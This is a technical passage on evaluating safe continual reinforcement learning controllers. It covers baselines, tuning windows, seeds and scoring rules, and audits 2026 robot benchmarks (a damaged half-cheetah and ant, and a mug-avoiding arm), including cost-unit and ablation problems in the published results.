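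Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea in *world models*, which are networks that predict the results of actions. Their modular model adds three new components for each task and freezes the old ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, its forgetting was 3.85, compared with 34.97 for a similar model without modules, and it learned new tasks about as quickly. However, the modular model did better only when both models used an image encoder already trained on demonstrations of every task. The researchers also tested old tasks only at the end of each phase, so they couldn't have detected a stability gap.

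None of these experiments includes a safety cost, and stored policies raise two safety problems that a forgetting score doesn't detect. The first is the delay before the controller finds the right policy. AMSC begins every phase with an untrained mask and needs some experience before it can retrieve an old one. Until then, a robot could fall or speed even though a good policy is stored. A benchmark should measure the safety cost and the number of steps until retrieval, with and without notification.

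The other problem is that AMSC compares conditions by their states, actions and rewards, but not their costs. If the half-cheetah's speed limit dropped from 3.2 to 1.6 metres per second and nothing else changed, the new condition would look very similar to the old one, so the controller would probably retrieve the policy that runs at 3 metres per second. Including cost would help, but only after the robot had broken the new limit often enough for the difference to show.

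## Comparing controllers fairly

A controller's return and cost after a change mean little on their own. If a half-cheetah earns a return of 600 per episode after losing a leg, the controller may have adapted well, or its old gait may still partly work. To tell these cases apart, a study needs reference controllers, equal tuning, enough runs, and a rule for weighing return against safety.

### Reference controllers

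| Reference controller | Question it helps answer | Notification it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless | How much return and safety come from doing nothing? | None |
| Frozen before the first change | Do the changes require any adaptation? | None |
| Trained in advance on many conditions, then frozen | Can one fixed policy cope with all of them? | None |
| Relearning from scratch in each phase | Does past experience help? | That a change happened |
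| One specialist per condition | What would perfect memory and instant recognition earn? | What the change was |
| Classical adaptive controller | Does the task need reinforcement learning? | Usually none, but it may need a model |

The frozen controller is the easiest of these to run, apart from the motionless one. The builder freezes a copy of the learner at the end of the first phase and runs it through the rest of the schedule. If this copy gets as much reward as the learners and is just as safe, the benchmark doesn't test adaptation, even if the changes look large.

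It also represents common practice. According to *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026), most reinforcement learning systems in use stop learning after training and are retrained only when their performance degrades. An operator has little reason to replace such a system with a learner that can't beat it.

The builder should run the frozen copy both with and without the random variation that the learner adds to its actions. With the variation, the copy differs from the learner only in that it doesn't learn. The copy without variation is the version an operator would probably deploy. The learner may earn more reward than the frozen copy but also break the speed limit more often, because it tries out new gaits.

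A controller trained in advance on many conditions is a harder baseline to beat. While designing their 2025 experiment, Coursey and colleagues found that a single policy could solve every condition if only properties such as mass or friction changed. They concluded that those changes didn't require continual learning, and removed legs instead. They don't give figures for this, but the finding suggests that a benchmark that varies only torso mass and floor friction may not test continual learning.

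This controller can train on the exact conditions in the schedule or on a range that excludes them. Training on the exact conditions shows how well it could do with perfect foresight, which is rarely available. If the controller does well only with that foresight, a learner could still be useful for faults that nobody predicted.

Relearning from scratch means starting each phase with a new network. A controller that does worse than this would do better if it discarded what it had learned. In the example run with phases A, B and A, the controller's positive-part violation was 400 when it first learned A and 150 when A returned. A new network would probably incur about 400 again, so earlier training reduced the violation by about 250.

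These runs need not take much extra computing, because new networks trained in the same condition are interchangeable. For example, a schedule of eight phases that uses three conditions needs only three sets of runs.

A specialist trains in one condition until it stops improving, and the benchmark doesn't count its violations during that training. At each change point, the benchmark switches to the specialist for the new condition. A learner can still outperform the specialists, since practice in one condition can improve a controller in another. But if it beats them by a wide margin, the builder should check that the specialists had enough training.

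Classical adaptive control is worth including when an engineer can write equations for the machine, as for a pole that gets heavier. Coursey and colleagues note that these methods often also assume that the unknown changes enter the equations linearly. Without such equations, the builder can try model-free variants, which engineers have used for fixed-wing drones in wind.

Suppose that after an injury a motionless controller scores 0 and a specialist scores 1,000. The frozen controller scores 300, a new network 550, the learner 600, and the controller trained in advance 700. The frozen controller's low score shows that the injury calls for adaptation. Experience gave the learner only a 50-point advantage over the new network. An operator who can list the likely injuries beforehand should use the controller trained in advance, which beat the learner without any learning on the robot.

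The comparison is fair only if the controllers get the same information. Keplinger and colleagues treat the component that detects changes as separate from the controller that acts on them. A benchmark builder can do likewise and attach the same detector to every controller that needs one. Otherwise, a new network started exactly at the change point may beat a learner that had to detect the change itself.

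### Tuning

Learning algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings that people choose before a run, such as the learning rate. In *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of choosing hyperparameters defeats the purpose of testing continual learning.

Researchers usually choose settings by testing each one over a run as long as the one they report. With Atari games, for example, both runs last 200 million frames. The chosen settings therefore suit changes that are supposed to be unexpected. An engineer installing a controller in a water treatment plant can't run the plant for its whole life, choose the best settings and start again.

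Hyperparameters strongly affect how an algorithm learns. DQN is one of the simplest deep reinforcement learning algorithms, but it has more than 14 of them, and they can make it learn slowly and steadily or quickly track recent events. Tuning them over the whole run is almost like choosing a different algorithm for each benchmark.

Mesbahi and colleagues propose limiting tuning to a percentage, k, of the run:

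1. Run each candidate setting for only the first k% of the steps.
2. Choose the best setting by a fixed rule, such as performance in the final tenth of that window.
3. Run the algorithm for the full length with that setting, using several random seeds.

Mesbahi and colleagues report that all the algorithms succeeded equally well when tuned over the whole run, so the results couldn't identify which were good at continual learning. Recent continual learning algorithms outperformed the standard ones when tuned on a fraction of the run.

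An earlier version of the paper, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiments in detail. In one task, the controller moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observations swap places every 10,000 steps. A run lasts 10 million steps, so a 1% tuning window covers about ten of the thousand swaps.

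According to the first version of *Tuning for the Unknown* (Mesbahi, Mastikhina and colleagues, 2024), DQN stayed stable when tuned over the whole run. When tuned on only the first 1% of the run, it did equally well or better at first, but its performance collapsed soon after the tuning window ended. The same thing happened on a pole-balancing task whose dynamics never changed, so changing dynamics alone can't explain the collapse.

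The short window favoured settings that learn quickly. On the catching task, it led to a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate chosen by tuning over the whole run. A controller tuned on the short window does well in the first 100,000 steps, but this tuning does not test whether it will still work after a million.

Several methods for preserving plasticity reduced the problem, but none helped everywhere. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, was the most consistent on the pole task but failed in a grid world where some objects switched between good and bad every 150,000 steps. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights worked best in the grid world but made a simulated quadruped worse at switching from walking to running.

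These experiments are strong evidence against tuning only over the whole run. But they don't include a safety cost, and DQN and SAC both learn from stored experience, unlike the on-policy algorithms in Coursey and colleagues' benchmark. The search also differed between methods. For example, some had an additional penalty strength to tune.

Mesbahi and colleagues suggest a window long enough for the controller to perform fairly well and to include some, but not all, of the changes. For a half-cheetah with eight equal phases, the first two phases would be a sensible window because they include one injury. DQN's performance over the whole run generally improved as the window got longer, so results for at least two window lengths are worth publishing.

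The percentage limits the length of each trial, but not the number of trials. The table of settings for DQN on the catching task has 960 combinations. If the researchers tried them all with ten seeds each, tuning took 960 million steps, 96 times the length of a full run.

Each of those trials can also break the safety constraint, and studies usually don't count violations during tuning. In the example run, the controller had a positive-part violation of 400 in the first phase and 1,050 in total. Tuning on that first phase with 50 settings and three seeds each would add 60,000 if every trial behaved similarly.

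If tuning represents trials on the real machine, the benchmark should add any safety violations during tuning to the total. If it represents preparation in a simulator, the benchmark can leave those violations out because they did no harm. The tuning conditions should then differ from the scored ones, since a simulator never matches the real machine exactly.

Each algorithm should also have the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing a setting. Coursey and colleagues instead tuned each kind of method on a different proxy task. For a soft constraint, a reasonable rule is to choose the setting with the highest return among those that keep cost within the limit or, if none do, the one that exceeds the limit least. The final runs need new seeds, because the best score among 50 settings is probably partly luck.

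Mesbahi and colleagues also tried choosing the setting whose worst seed did best, which tended to select lower learning rates and more exploration. This rule makes sense for safety, but the builder should apply it to cost as well as return, since more exploration can cause more violations.

### Held-out conditions

Limiting the tuning window helps only if the later phases contain something new. The clearest test is to keep some conditions out of both training and tuning. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) did this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a diabetes simulator in which each patient responds differently to food and insulin.

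The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one. The controller recommends insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient doesn't always follow the advice. For each of the three diabetes types and three age groups, the researchers trained eight safe learning algorithms on one patient. They then tested the resulting policies on patients not used in training, without further learning.

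The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A separate risk index gives extra weight to dangerously low glucose. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients, and none met either on the unseen ones. Time in range for those seven fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, had a time in range below 40% on both groups, so its small improvement on unseen patients isn't evidence of good transfer.

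The drop is large and consistent, but training and evaluation differed in two ways that complicate it. The requirements are clinical measures, while the algorithms trained on a separate cost that includes penalties for frequent interventions. The researchers checked that this cost rises with the risk index. Episodes also lasted seven days in evaluation but only one day in training. Unless the results for the training patients also come from seven-day episodes, the extra length may explain some of the gap.

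Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that filters the controller's actions at test time. It predicts each patient's glucose for up to two hours under several likely actions and discourages those that would take glucose too low or too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield gives the patient carbohydrates and blocks insulin. The policy stays fixed, but the shield adjusts its predictions using the patient's recent data.

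The paper's headline result is a gain in time in range of 13–14% for two strong algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPO. These gains are percentage points, and they apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump:

| Diabetes type | PPO-Lag | CPO | Average of all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | +8.1 | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| Type 2, pump | +14.2 | +13.5 | +7.8 |
| Type 2, no pump | +4.5 | +5.2 | +4.4 |

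The paper gives the average for type 1 as 6.08 points, but the eight values in its table average 4.5. Without the two algorithms that got slightly worse, the average is about 6.1.

When each algorithm's results were averaged for each diabetes type, the shield still increased the number of combinations that met both requirements from 2 to 14 out of 24. But for type 2 diabetes without a pump, it made glucose more variable for three algorithms, including PPO-Lag.

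A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again. But the fixed rules could beat the predictive shield when the policy was very poor, because the predictive shield chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability. A benchmark should therefore include a simple rule-based shield for comparison.

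This testbed measures transfer to new patients, but the policies don't keep learning, the patients don't form a sequence, and no condition returns. It therefore can't measure forgetting or count the violations a controller commits while it learns to treat a new patient. Since each policy trained on a single patient, the main comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap would have closed with more varied training.

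A continual learning benchmark can also use held-out conditions. For the half-cheetah, developers could train and tune the controller on the intact robot and on one missing a back leg, then score it on a schedule that also includes a robot missing a front leg. If the changes are numerical, the benchmark should separate new values inside the training range from those outside it. A controller trained with floor friction of 0.8 and 1.2 will probably handle 1.0 much more easily than 0.3.

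Held-out conditions also lose their value as researchers repeatedly develop methods against them. A benchmark can avoid this by publishing the rule that generates its schedules and drawing new schedules for each round of comparisons. Any model inside a shield must follow the same restrictions as the policy, or it can leak information about the test conditions.

### Random seeds and uncertainty

A *random seed* fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the network's initial weights, the exploration and the starting positions. Two runs with different seeds can end very differently even when everything else is the same. If n runs have a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

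$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where t depends on the number of runs. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, while the interval describes how precisely the study has measured their average. The interval works best when results are roughly bell-shaped, which violation counts often aren't.

Rare disasters need even more runs than average return does. The table gives the interval for a standard deviation of 100, along with the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, when no run has failed:

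| Seeds | 95% interval for the mean | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±124 | 45% |
| 10 | ±72 | 26% |
| 30 | ±37 | 10% |

A controller that gets five half-cheetahs through a run undamaged could still wreck nearly half of the robots it controls. Five seeds may be enough to detect a big difference in average return, but they provide almost no assurance about rare failures.

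Readers should check what an error band represents. Mesbahi and colleagues use 95% intervals for DQN but standard errors for the quadruped. With ten seeds, a 95% interval is more than twice as wide as a band of one standard error on each side. Readers should also check any reported spread of zero. In the diabetes results, the CRPO algorithm has a spread of 0.00 on all three measures for type 2 diabetes without a pump, which would be very unlikely across several independent runs.

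Researchers must also keep spread across seeds separate from spread across conditions. Suppose a controller earns 1,600 with both legs, 1,000 without the back leg and 400 without the front leg, and gets these same returns with each of five seeds. Its results are perfectly repeatable, but pooling all 15 returns gives a standard deviation of 507, which makes the controller look very unreliable.

A second controller that earns 50 more in every condition with every seed is clearly better, but the pooled figures, 1,000 ± 507 and 1,050 ± 507, would look almost the same.

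Pooling can also make results seem too certain. A seed that starts badly may do badly in all three conditions, so those three results aren't independent. If a researcher treats all 15 results from five seeds as independent, the confidence interval can be much too narrow.

Coursey and colleagues (2026) report spreads that pool seeds and conditions. On the robot arm, for example, PPO's total cost is 112,210 ± 245,724. Readers can't tell from this whether a few seeds went badly wrong, which would suggest unreliable learning, or one job was much more dangerous than the others, which would suggest a weakness in that condition.

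A better approach is to give the mean and interval for each condition separately. For an overall figure, the researcher can first average each seed's results across the conditions, then calculate the interval from those seed averages. If the benchmark uses several schedules, the researcher should also report the spread across them separately.

The worst condition needs its own figure, because an average can hide it. An average time in range of 76% over nine patients could mean that every patient was at 76%, or that eight were at 83% and one was at 20%.

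### Rules for a joint verdict

Even with precise measurements, a study needs a way to compare a controller that has a higher return with one that is safer. Controller X, the spiking controller from the example run, has a mean return of 800. Controller Y, the steady controller, has a mean return of 700 and a cost of 9 in every episode. The cost limit is 10. A motionless controller has a return and cost of zero.

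| Measure or rule | X | Y | Motionless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 800 | 700 | 0 |
| Mean cost | 8.78 | 9.00 | 0 |
| Positive-part violation | 1,050 | 0 | 0 |
| Return minus 5 per unit of cost | 756 | 655 | 0 |
| No episode above the limit, then highest return | Rejected | First | Last |
| Undominated on return and mean cost | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undominated on return and positive-part violation | Yes | Yes | No |

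**A penalty** combines return and cost into a single score, but someone has to choose the weight, which sets how much return a unit of cost is worth. Changing the weight wouldn't help Y here, because X has both a higher return and a lower mean cost. If the penalty applied only to cost above the limit, Y would score higher than X once the weight exceeded about 28.6 per unit, because X's excess averages 3.5 per episode.

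A penalty makes sense if the exchange rate is real, such as the price of replacing a worn part. It is harder to justify for injuries or crashes. It can also favour one of the algorithms being compared. Coursey and colleagues trained one of their algorithms on a reward that subtracts 5 per unit of cost, so scoring every algorithm with that formula would give the one trained on it an advantage.

**A safety gate** rejects controllers that break a rule, then ranks the rest by return. If the rule allows no episode above the limit, the gate rejects X and ranks Y first. The motionless controller passes but comes last. Without Y in the study, the motionless controller would win, so the gate should also require a minimum return.

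The gate has to match the type of constraint. X keeps its mean cost within the limit in all three phases, so it passes a gate designed for a soft constraint and beats Y. It would also pass a gate that ignored the first 20 episodes of each phase. A researcher who chose the gate after seeing the results could therefore make either controller win.

The benchmark should apply the gate to each seed separately, after subtracting any unavoidable violations, and publish the share that pass.

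**A list of undominated controllers** requires no weights on the measures and no strict cut-off. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The list includes every controller that no other controller dominates.

The list still depends heavily on the choice of measures. X dominates Y on return and mean cost, but not on return and positive-part violation. X, Y and the motionless controller all stay on the list if researchers use all three measures. Adding measures generally makes the list longer, so researchers should choose a few before the experiment. They should require a minimum return here too.

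Random variation can change the list too. Among the unshielded algorithms in the diabetes study, only CUP and CPO are undominated on average time in range and risk index for unseen patients. CPO has the lower risk index, and CUP has the higher time in range, 77.7% against 76.7%. But these percentages have spreads of 4.9 and 4.0 points, so the one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Kwon and colleagues plot the two measures against each other, with a faint point for each seed and a larger one for each average. This works well because readers can see how much the runs overlap. Researchers can also resample the seeds repeatedly and report how often each controller is on the list. A controller that is on it in 95% of the resamples has a much stronger claim to a place there than one that is on it in 55%.

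## A worked audit of three robot environments published in 2026

The three robot environments that Coursey and colleagues published in April 2026 have a separate cost, a schedule of changes and exact re-entry, which none of the standard suites combines. The data don't support the paper's broad conclusion that there is a fundamental tension between keeping a controller safe and stopping it from forgetting. On the two running robots, some controllers kept their average cost within the limit and forgot roughly as little as ordinary PPO. On the robot arm, the cost limit was probably so strict that no controller met it.

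### The environments

Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity and Damaged Ant Velocity use the same schedule, with a million steps in each phase:

| Phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing legs | None | Back | None | Front | Back | None | Front | None |

The half-cheetah loses one leg at a time, while the four-legged ant loses both back legs or both front legs. Commands to the missing joints have no effect, and their sensor readings disappear. If the software fills those gaps with a constant, the network's inputs identify which body it is controlling, even without a separate signal that the body has changed.

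The cost is 1 for every step in which the robot exceeds the speed limit that Safety-Gymnasium sets for the intact robot. That limit is 3.2096 m/s for the half-cheetah and 2.6222 m/s for the ant.

The intact robot returns three times but each injury only once, so each run gives one measurement of how well the controller remembered each injury. Coursey and colleagues used the same robots and schedule in 2025 with three algorithms. The 2026 paper adds five algorithms and a robot arm.

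The arm environment, Safe Continual World, has three tasks: closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer. Each lasts 2 million steps, and the sequence then repeats once. Coursey and colleagues first tried the ten tasks of Continual World, but on-policy algorithms couldn't reliably learn most of them in the time available. They instead chose three that all require the arm to reach forward and push something, so that practice on one could help with the others.

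A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random position that the controller can observe. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which is 90 when the mug is lying on the table. An episode lasts 500 steps and continues after the mug falls, so the arm could in theory stand it up again.

In all three environments, changes are abrupt and large, the controller is told of each change, and safety is a soft constraint. The EWC methods rely most on being told when a change happens, because they save their weights at each change point.

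### The eight algorithms

PPO is the ordinary baseline and ignores both safety and forgetting. Three algorithms have a cost limit but no special memory:

- CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. It builds on TRPO, a relative of PPO.
- PPO-Lag subtracts a multiple of the cost during learning. It raises the multiplier when episodes exceed the limit and lowers it when they don't.
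- CPPO-PID also adjusts a multiplier, but bases it on the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the cost is rising.

Two algorithms try to retain old skills but ignore cost. Experience replay keeps the last 5 million steps and uses equal amounts of old and new data in each update. PPO+EWC adds a penalty for changing important weights,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

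where θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value at the end of an earlier phase, F_i is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance measures how strongly the weight affected the probability of the actions chosen in that phase. Each completed phase adds another penalty, so there are seven by the last phase of the running benchmarks.

The remaining two algorithms are attempts to make PPO+EWC safe. Safe EWC subtracts 5 from the reward for every unit of cost. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged and divides each step's contribution to F_i by 1 plus that step's cost, which reduces the importance of weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

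CF-EWC can't do much on the running robots. The cost there is either 0 or 1, so the algorithm can at most halve a weight's importance. If every step were unsafe, that would be the same as halving λ. The method also doesn't discourage new violations, so it's unsurprising that its costs stayed close to those of PPO+EWC.

### The published results

These are the averages for the running robots. Forgetting is measured by the normalised score, which can make a controller that learned little look better than it is. The replay method ran out of memory on the ant robot.

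| Algorithm | Half-cheetah return | Forgetting | Total cost | Ant return | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
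| Replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

On the arm, Coursey and colleagues measured success and forgetting by the share of attempts that completed the job:

| Algorithm | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
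| PPO-Lag | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Coursey and colleagues consider Safe EWC the best compromise in all three environments. But these tables don't show which controllers met the cost limit, because the limit applies to each episode and the tables report total cost in a different unit.

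### What total cost measures

The papers define total cost as the sum of the costs recorded in a condition, divided by the number of visits to that condition. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues said the record contains one cost for each training step, but this doesn't fit the results.

PPO's total cost on the intact half-cheetah was 20,007 per visit. If the record had one entry per step, the robot would have broken the 3.2 m/s speed limit on only 2% of a million steps. But its final return was 3,892, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*. Since the reward never exceeds the forward speed, the robot must have averaged at least 3.9 m/s by the end of training. It couldn't have done that while staying under the limit almost all the time.

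The numbers make sense if each entry in the record is instead the average episode cost over one training batch. The experiments adapt code from SafePO, whose *Safe Policy Optimization* lists a default batch of 20,000 steps. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists the same default for a similar library. A phase of a million steps would then have 50 batches, so dividing the total cost by 50 would give the average cost per episode. For PPO on the intact half-cheetah, that average is 400, or 40% of steps above the speed limit.

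Here are the converted figures for six of the algorithms. The cost limit for CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID was 25 per episode.

| Algorithm | Half-cheetah, intact | Back leg missing | Front leg missing | Ant, intact | Back legs missing | Front legs missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 400 | 24 | 18 | 287 | 108 | 156 |
| PPO+EWC | 352 | 20 | 13 | 358 | 106 | 200 |
| CPO | 17 | 12 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
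| PPO-Lag | 32 | 16 | 2 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| CPPO-PID | 21 | 11 | 2 | 17 | 12 | 19 |
| Safe EWC | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

This conversion is an inference, and the code or raw logs would confirm or refute it. But the three algorithms with a limit of 25 mostly end up a little below 25, which would be a strange coincidence if the unit were wrong.

If the conversion is right, PPO met the limit on both injured half-cheetahs, although it does not take the limit into account. The constraint therefore tested very little in four of the eight phases. The ant is a much better test, because PPO far exceeded the limit with all three bodies.

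The conversion also shows that Safe EWC had the lowest total cost on both running robots partly because it trained under a stricter rule. Its penalty applies to every unsafe step, while the other safe methods may take up to 25 unsafe steps per episode to earn more reward. Under a soft constraint with a limit of 25, an average cost of 9 is no better than 17. A fair comparison could give the other methods a limit of about 8 or penalise Safe EWC only for cost above 25.

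These are averages over a whole visit. They don't show whether a controller greatly exceeded the limit just after a change.

### The arm's cost limit

Coursey and colleagues also used a limit of 25 on the arm, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine. But in the software they adapted, SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* compares a limit of 25 with the total cost of an episode, not with the tilt at one moment.

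If the mug tips over at the start of an episode, the episode's cost is 90 × 500 = 45,000. A single step with the mug on its side adds 90, more than three times the limit of 25 for the whole episode. To average 25 per episode, a controller could knock over the mug at the start of only one episode in 1,800. A constant tilt of 25 degrees, which Coursey and colleagues meant to allow, would give a cost of 12,500.

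The arm's phases are twice as long, so they would have 100 batches at the default size. Converted in the same way, the average cost per episode ranges from 43 for PPO on the button to 2,898 for PPO on the faucet. Neither limit gives a useful test, because every algorithm, including those that ignored the mug, averaged more than 25 and well below 12,500 on every job.

The strict limit could also explain why the safe methods failed at the jobs. PPO-Lag increases its multiplier, λ, as long as the average cost stays above the limit. With the published settings, λ can rise by roughly 0.03 per batch, so it could reach about 3 by the end of the first phase and 19 by the end of the run. SafePO combines reward and cost in the proportions 1 to λ. Ignoring differences in their scale, cost would account for about 75% of the learning signal after one phase and 95% at the end. CPPO-PID adds up all past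 violations, so its penalty can grow even faster.

Safe EWC doesn't use the limit, but its penalty had a similar problem. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues ran PPO+EWC on the running robots and divided the highest reward by the highest cost to get a penalty value of 5. They kept this value for the arm and acknowledge that reward scaling can reduce task success. With a value of 5, a speeding robot loses 5 points per step, but an arm with a fallen mug loses 450.

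Coursey and colleagues attribute the low success rates to an inherent difficulty in balancing safety with the task. The button results cast some doubt on this. PPO succeeded every time and had the lowest total cost of any algorithm, 4,296, while PPO-Lag succeeded 28% of the time and had the highest, 121,709. Both totals vary enormously between runs, but an arm that goes straight to the button may be less likely to hit the mug than one that fumbles.

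### Forgetting on the half-cheetah

PPO, PPO+EWC and CPPO-PID all scored 0.242 for normalised forgetting, so EWC gave no measurable benefit on its own. The losses in return before normalisation point the same way:

| Algorithm | Intact | Back leg missing | Front leg missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 591 | 1,124 | 266 | 660 |
| PPO+EWC | 694 | 903 | 350 | 649 |
| CPPO-PID | 273 | 871 | 407 | 517 |
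| Safe EWC | 363 | 703 | 165 | 411 |
| CPO | 813 | 2,078 | 976 | 1,289 |

PPO+EWC forgot more than PPO in two of the three conditions. CPPO-PID lost less return than either, but its normalised score is the same because it had learned less. The published scores match the average loss divided by the sum of the final return and about 650, presumably because an untrained network starts with a return of about −650.

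The lack of a PPO baseline weakens the main conclusion from 2025. Coursey and colleagues found that PPO+EWC forgot less than CPO on the intact robot and with the front leg missing, and took this as a benefit of continual learning. That comparison left out plain PPO, although a tuning experiment with one injury had shown that adding EWC to PPO reduced forgetting. The 2026 results show no clear benefit from adding EWC across the full schedule, and suggest that PPO forgets less than CPO on this robot with or without it.

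CPO's poor retention is unlikely to be noise. Its average loss is 629 points higher than PPO's, which is about four standard errors if the three conditions vary independently. With the back leg missing, CPO lost more than its final return of 1,657, so its return on re-entry was probably below zero.

But CPO differs from PPO in more than its cost limit. It uses TRPO, and on the half-cheetah it has a higher learning rate and 128 units per network layer instead of 32. It also got the highest reward with the back leg missing, so its reward had further to fall. Only a run of TRPO without a cost limit could show whether the constraint caused the extra forgetting.

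Replay had the best normalised score, 0.173, but a return of only 505. Its total cost of 667 is weak evidence of safety because the robot was moving so slowly. With the back leg missing, its return was 210, and it had little to forget because it had never learned a gait.

Coursey and colleagues measured re-entry by averaging the first 20 episodes, which on the half-cheetah is exactly one batch of 20,000 steps. The advantage is that, if they used the default batch size, the controller hadn't yet updated its network, so relearning couldn't hide the forgetting.

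### An ablation with identical results

Coursey and colleagues also tested whether Safe EWC works better with its penalty in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that learning minimises. On the half-cheetah, they reported:

| Where the penalty goes | Return | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1,631.3 ± 240.6 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| Loss | 2,036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |

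The paper suggests that the penalty was too weak relative to the other terms in the loss. But every number in the second row, including the spreads, is identical to the result for PPO+EWC, which has no safety penalty.

This could be a copying error. It could also be a real result if the training code added the recorded cost to the loss as a constant. Training adjusts each weight according to how changing it would change the loss. The recorded cost is already fixed at that point and doesn't change with the weights, so multiplying it by 5 or 5,000 has no effect on training. With the same random seeds, the runs would then match PPO+EWC exactly.

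Either way, the ablation doesn't compare two working safety penalties. The experiment would need a loss term that depends on the policy, such as the one in PPO-Lag, which makes actions less likely if they lead to more cost than expected.

### Forgetting on the ant

The ant's forgetting scores are close to zero for every algorithm except CPO. This seems to mean that the others remembered almost everything, but the averages combine large gains and losses:

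| Algorithm | Intact | Back legs missing | Front legs missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −211 | −148 | 602 | 81 |
| PPO+EWC | −328 | −250 | 677 | 33 |
| CF-EWC | −311 | −207 | 595 | 25 |
| PPO-Lag | −222 | −310 | 537 | 2 |
| CPPO-PID | −200 | −54 | 375 | 40 |
| Safe EWC | −198 | −115 | 783 | 156 |
| CPO | 358 | 1,310 | 1,075 | 914 |

PPO-Lag's score of 0.001 combines a loss of 537 points in one condition with gains of 222 and 310 points in the other two. Every algorithm lost some of its learned ability to walk without front legs.

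The schedule may explain this pattern. The controller first loses its back legs after a million steps, when it is still learning to walk, so it can do better when that injury returns because its walking has improved overall. It first loses its front legs after 3 million steps, when it is more skilled and has more to forget. Coursey and colleagues note that most methods approached their best performance only near the end of the run. Swapping the two injuries in half the runs would show whether the difference comes from the legs or the order.

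### Does safety conflict with retention?

On the half-cheetah, CPPO-PID had a thirteenth of PPO's total cost and the same forgetting score. Adding a safety penalty to PPO+EWC reduced both cost and forgetting. Neither safer method forgot more than its baseline, which suggests that safety and retention are not in fundamental conflict. Safe EWC forgot less than CPPO-PID on average, but the difference is about one standard error.

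On the ant, CPPO-PID forgot less than PPO (0.013 against 0.022), and its total cost was less than a tenth of PPO's. In the one condition where all the controllers forgot, CPPO-PID lost the least return. Safe EWC, however, forgot more than PPO+EWC (0.051 against 0.008). The individual losses of return vary by hundreds of points between runs, so these results are weak evidence of a conflict between safety and retention.

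Both running robots clearly show a tension between safety and return. A robot that earns reward for speed must give up some reward to obey a speed limit. Coursey and colleagues point out this trade-off, which would exist even if the robot never changed.

The arm results are inconclusive. PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID and Safe EWC succeeded too rarely for their forgetting scores to mean much. CPPO-PID's score of −0.618, for example, is an average improvement of less than one percentage point divided by a success rate of about 1%. CPO was the only safe method that learned the tasks. It forgot less than PPO on the faucet (0.37 against 0.76) but more on the button (0.24 against 0.01) and the drawer (0.81 against 0.40).

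The arm provides the best evidence that a controller can become unsafe when conditions change. CPO's cost spiked when the button task first replaced the faucet task and again when the button task returned, while Safe EWC avoided both spikes.

The second spike is the stronger evidence of forgetting, because the first happened on a job CPO had never practised. Safe EWC avoided a spike at the change point but was no safer than CPO on the button job overall. Over all its button training, Safe EWC had five times CPO's total cost (42,172 against 8,388) and succeeded 39% of the time, while CPO always succeeded.

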